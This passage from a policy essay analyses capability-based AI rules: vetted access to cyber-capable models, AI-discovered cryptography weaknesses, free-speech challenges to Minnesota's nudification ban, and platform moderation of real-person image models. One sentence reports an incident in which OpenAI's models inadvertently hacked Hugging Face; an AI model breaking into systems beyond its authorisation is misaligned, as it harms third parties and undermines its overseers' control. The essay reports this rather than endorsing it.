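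The programme's rules do not exclude people by nationality, but a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government, and it may not want to tell another state which of its systems it is testing. Its access would also depend on American policy. The June export controls covered all foreign nationals, and a hospital in Lisbon that relied on Mythos would have lost it the day they took effect, along with everyone else.

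Vetted access can still be worthwhile despite these exclusions. Two days and a passport are a modest requirement for an independent researcher if the alternative is no access for anyone outside a large company. A private company's control over access is a harder problem. The company sets the criteria and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the same company decides.

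Vetting also checks only the customer. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a July incident in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking the identity of outside users would not have prevented it.

### Exceptions for research, consent and skill

Lawmakers can protect lawful users in other ways, and each requires somebody to establish a different fact.

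| Protection | What someone has to verify | How people can abuse it | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The user's identity, employer and past work | Stolen accounts, front companies, dishonest staff | Newcomers and people without an institution |
| Research exception | That the user's purpose is research | Calling an attack research | Unaffiliated researchers, if officials look for an employer |
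| Consent exception | That the right person agreed to this particular use | Forged documents or pressure | People who agreed but cannot prove it |
| Skill exception | That a person, and not the tool, supplied the skill | Skilled offenders | Beginners, and disabled people who depend on the tool |

A research exception may or may not require permission in advance. Britain's planned defence for testing image generators covers only people the government authorises, so it is a form of state-run vetted access. An exception that needs no permission, like the export-control exception for sharing software vulnerabilities, lets people act quickly. But a court may decide years later whether their work was research, and cautious researchers may not want to take that risk.

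Consent is the natural test for intimate images. To apply it, a service would have to check that the person in the photograph is the person who agreed, probably by comparing the face with an identity document. A performer who wants to edit her own pictures would then have to give her passport to a company that handles nude images, and a data breach there could make her legal name public.

In computer security, the owner of a system can consent to an attack on it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. The same approach doesn't work in biology, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect.

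Minnesota's exception for skilled human work depends on a distinction that is weakening, because AI models increasingly supply the skill themselves. The argument for giving experts more access is stronger in biology. Companies set their thresholds mainly around help to novices, because a model adds less to what a trained virologist can already do. But a malicious virologist is more likely than a novice to succeed with whatever the model adds. The certificates in Anthropic's programme serve as a skill test, but the company also checks identity and employment, which seems wiser than relying on skill alone.

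These checks cannot stop someone who has downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, so vetted access is most useful while hosted models remain much more capable than open-weight ones.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is the hardest of the three fields for vetted access. A weakness in a widely used encryption method affects every product that relies on it, whereas a flaw in one program usually has one maker who can repair it. Replacing an encryption method can take years, and in the meantime an attacker can store encrypted messages and read them once the weakness becomes practical to exploit.

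Cryptographers learn which methods to trust by attacking them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two such attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a version of AES, a widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without giving criminals anything to exploit immediately.

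Publication also let others check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that this was easy for HAWK because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was subtler. A machine-checked proof can help in such cases, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. Green also argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", since the world is already replacing its older methods and can test the new ones before relying on them.

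The findings announced in December were more dangerous. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so only a small group can check the findings. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

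The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the attacks are serious but still need too much computing power to be practical. Because the companies named no algorithm, outsiders have to rely on the officials' assessments.

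Whether the government tried to stop the research is also disputed. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this work and confine anything further to a small team working closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on these reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Two news organisations reporting the same request is fairly good evidence that officials asked for something, but the exact terms remain uncertain.

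Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for caution in disclosing such discoveries but against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. The article discloses that she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate, and accepts that defenders sometimes need time before details are published. But she thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause at home would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

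How persuasive this argument is depends on how far behind the adversaries are and how well the companies protect their work. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal it. Suppose an American company could complete a practical attack in 6 months, a foreign rival working alone would need 24 months, and replacing the old encryption takes 18 months. If the company continues and spies steal the result at once, they can use it for a year before the replacement is complete. If the company stops, the rival completes its attack six months after the old encryption has been replaced.

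If a rival were only 9 months from success, the pause would shorten the dangerous period from 12 months to 9, and defenders would know less about which systems to replace first. Secure laboratories would weaken the case for a pause even more, because research would then inform only defenders. None of these numbers is public. Goldwasser's argument is convincing against a permanent halt, but it doesn't rule out a short pause while the companies improve their security.

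The reported alternative, a small team working closely with the NSA, would be the most restrictive form of vetted access. The NSA would decide who could do the research and would also be among those with the most to gain from it, since it breaks codes as well as protecting American systems. It would have a reason to delay disclosing any weakness it wanted to keep using. Its public call for a faster move to the new standards suggests that it put defence first this time.

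Other researchers may feel the effects mainly through the companies' products. Anthropic and OpenAI quote Goldwasser's warning about slowing legitimate research, but in the same statement they say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A university cryptographer looking for weaknesses in a common cipher is also trying to develop such attacks.

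The three levels of Anthropic's programme do not mention this kind of work, and the existing checks would suit it badly. A mathematician does not need a penetration testing certificate, and no system owner can authorise her to attack a widely used algorithm. Her result would be a proof, which she would normally expect to publish.

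## Is a rule against a capability a restriction on speech?

American law protects a published proof or a painting as speech, but whether it protects the software that produces them is less clear. The answer could decide whether courts uphold a capability rule. American judges have begun to face the question in a lawsuit that xAI, the maker of Grok, filed in July 2026 against Minnesota's nudification law.

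### The American tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". A court first decides whether a law restricts speech or only conduct, such as selling untested medicine. A law that restricts only conduct needs little justification. If the law restricts speech, the court then decides whether it is content-based or content-neutral.

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on songs about politicians is content-based, while a volume limit on all outdoor music is content-neutral. Content-based laws face **strict scrutiny**, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most laws held to this test fail it. Content-neutral laws face **intermediate scrutiny**, which requires that the law serve a substantial state interest that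 would be served less well without it, and that it not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Some speech has almost no protection. States can ban sexual images of real children and the sale of obscenity, which is sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value.

Under the **overbreadth** doctrine, a court can strike down a whole law because it covers too much protected speech, even if many of its applications are valid. The challenger must show that the invalid applications are substantial compared with the valid ones. The court considers only speech the law covers. If Minnesota's law covered 1,000 of the million pictures a service made in a day, a court would ask how many of those 1,000 were satire or medical images and disregard the other 999,000.

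### A function or a depiction?

Supporters of capability rules say they regulate what a machine does. Their main precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against publishing DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can read code and learn from it, so code has some protection as speech. But DeCSS also made a computer unlock a disc, and the court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted that function.

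*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on this reasoning and on two later appeals court decisions. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), judges compared trading in lock-breaking software to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops, which isn't expression even though books are. In 2026, another appeals court rejected a free-speech claim for computer code used to make 3D-printed guns.

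Opponents reply that banning a function defined by what it depicts is content regulation at an earlier stage. DeCSS unlocks every film in the same way, and an inspector can confirm that it works without watching any of them. But to decide whether an image editor has nudified someone, the inspector has to look at the picture and judge which body parts it shows, whose they appear to be and how realistic they are. If a legislature banned software that draws the president as a clown, few people would accept that the law merely regulated a drawing function.

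The opponents have the better argument about image generators, but the *Corley* reasoning fits some other capabilities. Whether a model has broken into a hospital's network, for example, does not depend on any message it conveys. Weapons advice is harder to classify, because a model that explains how to grow a pathogen produces text for a person to read. A state could still defend a rule against such advice under strict scrutiny, since preventing mass death is a compelling interest.

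Opponents also cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged American export rules in the 1990s because they required a licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was expression and that the licensing system was unlawful. The ruling is not binding because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the judges reached a new decision.

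Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take *Bernstein* to mean that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They say the appeals court rejected the idea that object code, the version of a program that only machines read, is speech, but the court left that question open. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, because even a model's developers can't read its weights as they would read source code.

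A restriction on model weights can raise a free-speech problem even if the weights aren't speech. xAI cites a 1983 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of newspaper ink and paper, though neither is speech. Minnesota answers that the case was brought by a newspaper, which publishes its own speech, whereas xAI only supplies a tool that other people use to speak. This distinction seems more relevant to who may sue than to whether the law restricts speech. A ban on cameras that can photograph protests would restrict photographers' speech even if only the manufacturer sued.

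### Synthetic images and model output

The leading decision on synthetic sexual images is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on pictures that "appear to be" of a minor in sexual conduct, including wholly computer-generated ones. The Court had earlier allowed bans on child pornography because making it involves abusing a child, but this ban also covered pictures whose production harmed no one.

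The government argued in *Ashcroft* that synthetic images made it harder to prosecute people who had real ones, since defendants could claim that theirs were computer-generated. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. This reasoning also bears on capability rules, because a ban on a general image model would stop people from using it to make lawful pictures as well as illegal ones.

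*Ashcroft* would be a serious obstacle to an American version of the EU's ban on generating sexual images of fictional children, unless lawmakers limited the ban to obscenity. It helps the operator of an undressing app much less, because the Court left alone a provision of the same law that covered altered photographs of real children, observing that such pictures affect those children's interests. The claim that synthetic pictures involve no victim is also weaker for image models, because some were trained on datasets that contained photographs of real abuse.

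Lower courts have applied these principles to AI since 2025, with mixed results. That February, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed one charge against Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of making obscene images of fictional children with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 precedent that protects the private possession of obscenity at home, but let charges of producing and distributing the images continue. The government appealed. On this reasoning, a state could punish someone for sharing such images but might struggle to punish someone for keeping a generator that they used only to make images for themselves.

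In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claimed that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death, and the company asked a Florida court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025, the judge said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling is one judge's early decision and was never reviewed on appeal.

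Fortune (2026) reports that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes because of free-speech protections, while Minnesota's survived a challenge in 2025. Both laws regulate particular content, so these outcomes are little guide to how courts would treat a rule on generators.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people create with a language model as their own speech, and to give the model no speech rights. This seems the most sensible approach. It also suits image editors, since a cartoonist who uses Grok to put a minister in a clown suit is making a political point.

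### xAI's case against Minnesota

The law passed with only one vote against it. Sunil (2026) reports in *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps* that penalties can reach $500,000 for each image and for each time someone accesses it. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The table sets out xAI's claims and the state's answers, as the attorney general's memorandum presents them.

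| xAI's claim | Minnesota's answer |
|---|---|
| The law is a content-based restriction, so strict scrutiny applies | It bans a software feature and targets no idea |
| It covers pictures that contain no nudity | It protects people's choice of what to show of their bodies |
| It has no exception for satire, art, journalism, education or medicine | People can make such pictures by other means |
| It bans pictures of people who consent | Consenting adults can take a real photograph |
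| It imposes liability without fault, even on companies that forbid nudification | xAI can identify the abuse but has not stopped it |
| Existing laws on sharing such images are less restrictive | The harm begins when somebody makes the image |

The second claim depends on the law's definition of an "intimate part", which Sunil says includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The state accepts that the law covers some swimwear. According to the memorandum, a photograph of a competitive swimmer in trunks is lawful, but editing a picture of a fully clothed man to put him in the same trunks is not. Minnesota's law therefore covers the kind of edit that made Grok notorious, which the EU ban generally does not cover.

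The wide definition makes satire a problem for the state. xAI's examples include Trump administration officials in bathing suits and two politicians, Chris Christie and J.B. Pritzker, facing each other in what look like sumo belts. The state gives two inconsistent answers. It says a satirist may use a program such as Photoshop, but not an automatic tool, to turn a politician into a shirtless strongman. It also says the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because it covers only pictures realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. If the second answer were right, the satirist could use the automatic tool too. The realism test also doesn't exempt all satire, since a picture can be an obvious joke and still show a chest that looks like the politician's own.

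The state's answer on consent is stronger, since most adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one. But that answer doesn't cover a patient who wants to see the likely result of reconstructive surgery, which can't be photographed before the operation.

The state's best evidence comes from xAI's own complaint, which lists 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests in 2026. Minnesota argues that so much abuse, despite existing laws on sharing images, shows that those laws are not enough because they don't stop the images at their source. However, the reports concern sexual images of children, which have no constitutional protection, so they are not evidence of how much satire or consensual material the law would block. xAI has the burden of proving overbreadth, but it supplied no figures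 on this.

xAI also admits that it can switch off nudification selectively. This helps the state, because the company can comply without withdrawing the rest of its image editor.

Minnesota's position on the central question, whether its law regulates content, is awkward. Its lawyers argue that the law is neutral because it regulates a software feature, but they defend it as narrow because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people's intimate parts, which is a description of content. Their fallback argument is that courts sometimes treat a law as neutral when it targets a harm rather than an idea. A narrower law, limited to nudity and to people who have not consented, would be much more likely to survive either level of scrutiny.

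The state also argues that xAI has no right to sue on its users' behalf. xAI's terms prohibit nudification, and it has sued a user over it, so the state says the company's interests conflict with those of the users whose pictures the law covers. This may be true of users who nudify pictures of strangers. It is less convincing for satirists, because xAI presumably wants to keep them as customers.

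The courts have not yet decided any of these arguments. On 31 July Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law temporarily because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September he refused again. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that he found the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". According to AI Challenge Watch's case record, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits.

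In August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). By then, xAI had begun to comply. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company changed Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, and that the judge took those changes into account.

xAI appealed and asked Judge Frank to suspend the law in the meantime. He refused that too, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. The company then went to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 2 October that court put the law on hold for the duration of the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) says its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

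Judges normally consider an appeal's chances before they suspend a law, so the October order is weak evidence that the appeals court took xAI's claims seriously. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the same court refused to block Minnesota's election-deepfake law because a challenger had waited 16 months. xAI's delay was only three months, which may explain the different result. The scope of the October order is uncertain. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of 31 July says xAI asked the court to bar enforcement "against xAI", while news reports describe the whole law as paused.

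### Licences, safety tests and secret research

Requiring permission before releasing a model raises the issue of **prior restraint**, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint. Mark and Scher examine two schemes, one that would require government approval for advanced models and another that would classify some AI research as secret.

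Under the approval scheme, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before training it, releasing its weights or offering it online. The scheme follows the example of the American agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Mark and Scher think courts would treat it as an "administrative" prior restraint and probably allow it, even if models or their output counted as speech. They expect more trouble from administrative law, because Congress would have to pass a new statute and agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

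The case for an AI approval scheme may rest on too optimistic a reading of the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set conditions for a state board that licensed films. The board had to decide quickly, and to stop a film it had to go to court and prove its case. An AI approval scheme would normally require the developer to prove safety instead. If courts applied *Freedman* in full, they might strike the scheme down for that reason alone.

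Courts do not require all the *Freedman* safeguards for a content-neutral permit, so the dispute over function and depiction matters here too. An agency acts much like an aircraft inspector when it refuses a licence because a model can break into power stations, but like a film censor when it refuses because of the model's output about the president. A published standard would help a court tell these cases apart, which is another reason to object to the unpublished American framework for frontier models.

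A duty to test a model and report the results is less restrictive, because it does not prevent a release. Developers could still object that it compels speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report whether a model broke into a test network is easier to defend, because the information is more factual.

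A rule requiring research to be kept secret would face the strictest test. Mark and Scher call classification a "classic" prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Academic research has the strongest claim to protection, and commercial research may have a somewhat weaker one. The NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography work would not be a prior restraint if the companies were truly free to refuse. A binding order against publishing would be one, and the companies could cite in their defense the officials' statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

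### The European test applied to the December ban

European courts do not have to settle whether software is speech before they can review a restriction on it. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as the information itself. The dispute then moves to whether the restriction is justified. Under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must meet three main conditions:

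- **Legality:** a law authorises it and is clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply.
- **Necessity:** it serves a legitimate aim, and a milder measure would not do so as well.
- **Proportionality:** its benefits justify the burden on expression.

Legality is probably the weakest point of the EU's ban on generators of intimate images and child abuse material. Providers risk fines from 2 December 2026 if their safeguards are not "reasonable and adequate", but the Commission will still be collecting comments on its draft guidelines five weeks later. European courts accept some open wording, especially when a law applies to companies that can take legal advice, so this objection is unlikely to invalidate the whole ban. It would be stronger for a small developer that received a large fine in the first few months.

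The aim is legitimate. European human rights law even requires governments to protect people from some abuses of this kind. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden because its law gave no adequate remedy to a 14-year-old girl whose stepfather had tried to secretly film her naked.

Punishing users, which a critic could propose as a milder alternative to the ban, may not be enough. According to evidence given to Minnesota's legislature and cited in the attorney general's memorandum, more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Police can't easily prosecute an unknown user in another country, but the company that runs an undressing site may be easier to find. That supports the part of the ban that covers tools made for this purpose.

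Whether the ban is proportionate depends mostly on its limits, which are fairly generous. It covers a short list of exposed body parts, allows pictures made with consent and exempts general-purpose systems with adequate safeguards. Minnesota's law has a wider list and, according to the state, also bans consensual pictures, so it would be harder to defend in a European court.

Two European decisions show how enforcement could still go wrong. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the authorities blocked an entire Google hosting service to stop one website, which also cut off a student's unrelated academic site. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the student's freedom of expression. In a 2022 case brought by Poland about copyright filters, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the law but said that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads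 would breach freedom of expression.

These decisions give grounds for interpreting "reasonable" safeguards to mean ones that also keep lawful pictures available. A regulator that forced a provider to remove all nudity from a general model, including in paintings and anatomical images, would have a weak case if a more selective filter were available.

The ban on producing sexual images of fictional children needs a different justification, because no identifiable person's privacy is at stake. The state must rely on indirect harms, such as the use of these images to groom children or the difficulty of telling them from photographs of real victims. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected arguments like these in 2002, but EU law has treated realistic sexual images of non-existent children as child pornography since 2011. Because the new entry extends that existing prohibition to the tools that make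 the images, it is easier to defend in Europe than it would be in the United States.

### Is it censorship?

Even if a capability rule passes every legal test, critics can still object that it lets officials or companies decide in advance what people may create. This objection is political, and it concerns how such rules work over time more than what the first ones forbid.

A list of forbidden capabilities can grow. The EU adopted its list of prohibited AI practices in 2024 and added two entries in 2026. Few people would object to those two, but detection methods don't limit which capabilities could be banned next. The classifier in *Evaluation without Generation* uses the same mathematics for any category of images, so a government with enough examples could try to build one that detects adaptors for generating caricatures of its leader.

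The paper acknowledges that capability is not an intrinsic property of an adaptor. Judging it also depends on choices made outside the mathematics, about expected use and what a platform will tolerate, and the paper calls the policy itself "partly normative". A platform that runs such a classifier without a written policy, or without people to check its decisions, could easily start to remove whatever causes it trouble.

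Capability rules also take effect before anyone has spoken, so there is no removal to appeal. An artist whose model cannot draw a subject has no picture to show a judge or a newspaper, and may not know whether the cause is a law, a company's caution or poor training images.

A content rule judges outputs that already exist, but it can also reduce what a model is able to produce. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, forbid AI services to generate, among other things, obscenity and content that undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and report it to the authorities. It must also correct the problem through measures such as further training, which leaves the model less able to produce similar content.

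China also tests for excessive refusals. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A limit on refusals does little for free expression when the state decides which requests are lawful.

The Chinese example suggests that how much a rule censors depends less on the stage at which it applies than on how broad its forbidden categories are and whether anyone can challenge them. A ban on content that "harms the country's image" can cover almost any criticism, while a ban on content that "shows an identifiable person's genitals without that person's consent" covers very little that anyone wants to say.

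Defenders of narrow capability rules add that regulating content can be more intrusive. Enforcing a rule about private pictures one picture at a time requires someone to look at what each user makes. If the software runs on a home computer, it would even mean scanning people's own devices. An inspector who wants to shut down a site sold as a way to undress strangers needs to examine only the site.

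This argument is convincing for tools built or sold for an illegal purpose, but much less so for general-purpose services under the EU's foreseeable-outcome test. Companies usually meet that test by checking prompts and outputs, so the capability rule leads them to inspect what every user asks for. Users of a hosted service may have little privacy from its operator anyway, but a legal duty gives the operator a reason to look more closely and keep records for longer.

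The argument also depends on agreement about what counts as harm. Many countries already make it a crime to share sexual images of children, or intimate images of adults without their consent, so a ban on tools made to produce them adds no new category of forbidden expression. A ban on models that can produce "misinformation" would add one, because people disagree about what the word covers and most false statements are lawful. If lawmakers could forbid a tool only when its output was already illegal, the list of banned capabilities would have a fairly firm limit. But a government could still outlaw criticism first and then ban tools that produce it. The rule also suits advanced models poorly, since much of the scientific knowledge that could help someone make weapons is lawful to publish.

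Lawmakers could restore something like an appeal by requiring hosted services to tell users when a filter has blocked a request and to offer human review of the decision. A medical illustrator could then contest a refusal much as a painter contests a removal. This would not help when the developer left an ability out during training, because there would be no refusal to review.

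## Do platform rules and bans keep the tools out of reach?

Private companies control most of the places where people find image generators, and they can remove a model or an app without a court order. Developers share models on marketplaces such as Civitai and Hugging Face, and publish the software that runs them on GitHub. Phone apps come mostly through Apple's and Google's stores. Each company has its own definition of a forbidden tool, and some are broader than any statute's.

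### How platforms define a forbidden tool

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy prohibits any project designed to make CSAM or NCII with AI, or that would "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" doing so. Staff examine a project in context, including how its developer has configured and marketed it. Under this broad purpose test, a general image editor is allowed, but the same code breaks the rule if its instructions hint at undressing people.

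Hugging Face has different rules for sexual material involving children and adults. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must reduce the risks before they share anything that someone could use to generate child sexual exploitation material, which comes close to a capability rule. For adults, the policy text that ConductAtlas reproduces restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent". This wording suits pictures better than models, since a model may not have produced any pictures yet.

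Sources disagree about whether Hugging Face's policy covers models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) quotes a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly every model of a celebrity. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids such models (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, July 2025).

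Google Play has for several years banned apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple's guidelines ban overtly sexual material. Such rules are easiest to apply to apps that advertise what they do. None of the unsafe face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues audited mentioned nudification in its store description, which may be why so many got into the stores.

| Platform | What the rule mainly depends on | Who decides | Can an uploader appeal? |
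|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Purpose and promotion | GitHub | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Consent for adults, possible output for children | Hugging Face, often after a report | Yes, through a channel for disputes |
| Civitai, since May 2025 | Whether a model depicts a real person | Civitai, under pressure from payment companies | The announcement mentions none |
| Google Play | What the app claims to do | Google | Yes |
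| Apple App Store | Sexual material in the app | Apple | Yes |

Platforms rarely test what an uploaded model can do. *Evaluation without Generation* explains that prompting each model and checking the results is impractical when users upload so many, so it introduces a way to screen adaptors without generating images.

A dispute with Hugging Face can be fairly informal. In *Illegal or restricted content*, for example, a staff member, no-mad, flagged a hosted app after a private report about pictures in its gallery. The owner could still edit the app, and no-mad offered to restore it once the owner added guardrails or removed the offending pictures. An uploader whose model simply resembles a real person has less to correct.

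Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, with consent as "a core value", according to ConductAtlas. Such discretion lets a company respond to new kinds of abuse but makes its decisions hard to predict. By 2023 model marketplaces had experimented with licences, limits on access and use, automated moderation and open discussion of their rules. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale examined the marketplaces' moderation that year. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, which reports on their findings, describes how Hugging Face took down models of China's leader but left up similar ones of the American president. China had recently blocked the platform. The timing does not prove that the block influenced the decision, but a published reason for each removal would have made this easier to judge.

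### Civitai before and after its ban on real people

Civitai once allowed models of real people as long as nobody posted sexual pictures of them on the site. Its policy prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins and colleagues noticed that this rule applied to the pictures advertising a model, not the model itself. An uploader could share a model of an actress with a few innocent portraits, and other users could download it and make whatever pictures they liked.

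Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader. They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, downloaded a total of 14.9 million times. One person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women.

These are models of identifiable people, and only some were made for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of them "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude". The share intended for sexual use is probably higher, because uploaders who wanted to keep a model online had good reason not to mention that purpose. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so their data cannot show what downloaders made.

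The team also examined 15,349 fairly popular models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open-weight family. About 1,880 of those on Civitai depicted identifiable people, compared with almost 200 on Hugging Face. None of the Hugging Face descriptions mentioned consent. The figures are not precisely comparable, because the team used different popularity thresholds for the two sites and counted only LoRA adaptors on Civitai. But they suggest that Civitai's looser wording attracted more of these models, and that Hugging Face did not consistently enforce its stricter wording.

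Uploads were concentrated among a small group. Of the 2,804 people who had shared a celebrity model on Civitai, 1,397 had shared only one. The other half had therefore shared about 96 percent of the models, and one user had uploaded 975. Banning the most active uploaders could have slowed the supply considerably, but others could have replaced them, since making a new model takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful home graphics card.

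Civitai enforced its rules on children more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. But the researchers searched by name and description, so they could have missed a model with a misleading label.

In May 2025 Civitai removed all depictions of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) says the ban applies "regardless of context or rating". Payment companies had made the change a condition of further talks, and Civitai had a week to complete it. Civitai had already made concessions to payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site had banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped creators from earning money from likenesses of real people.

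Civitai also cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, but these did not require such a broad ban. Mai and colleagues explain that the Act makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and gives platforms 48 hours to remove it after a valid request. It does not prohibit models that can generate clothed images of celebrities. Pressure from payment processors therefore explains the breadth of the ban better than the law does.

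A ban on all likenesses is easy to apply because moderators don't have to assess anyone's purpose or consent. It also removes a lot of lawful work. Civitai's own example is fan art of Indiana Jones, which depicts the actor Harrison Ford. The rule seems to cover a woman who trains an adaptor on her own face for her own illustrations, even if she can prove her consent. The deleted models that 404 Media traced included two of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used to mock him. Civitai said it was working on standards for verifying consent that might let some models return.

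Other lawful users lost access soon afterwards. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted models related to pornography or real celebrities, which would include pornographic models that depict nobody real. In July, the developer of Stable Diffusion changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit uses. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) says Civitai had to remove the developer's core models from its image generator. Both changes would affect an artist who makes explicit pictures of consenting adults, without any finding that the artist had broken the law.

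404 Media cites research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic showing that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under its ban. But the company had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. By July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted model's new location.

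Roughly a tenth of the deleted models were therefore available again within about two months. They were harder to find, which may have put off casual users. The archive also identified each model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Hugging Face could use these hashes to find exact copies, but even a slight change to a file would change its hash. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make these images, concludes that action by one platform can work but is not enough unless other providers coordinate with it.

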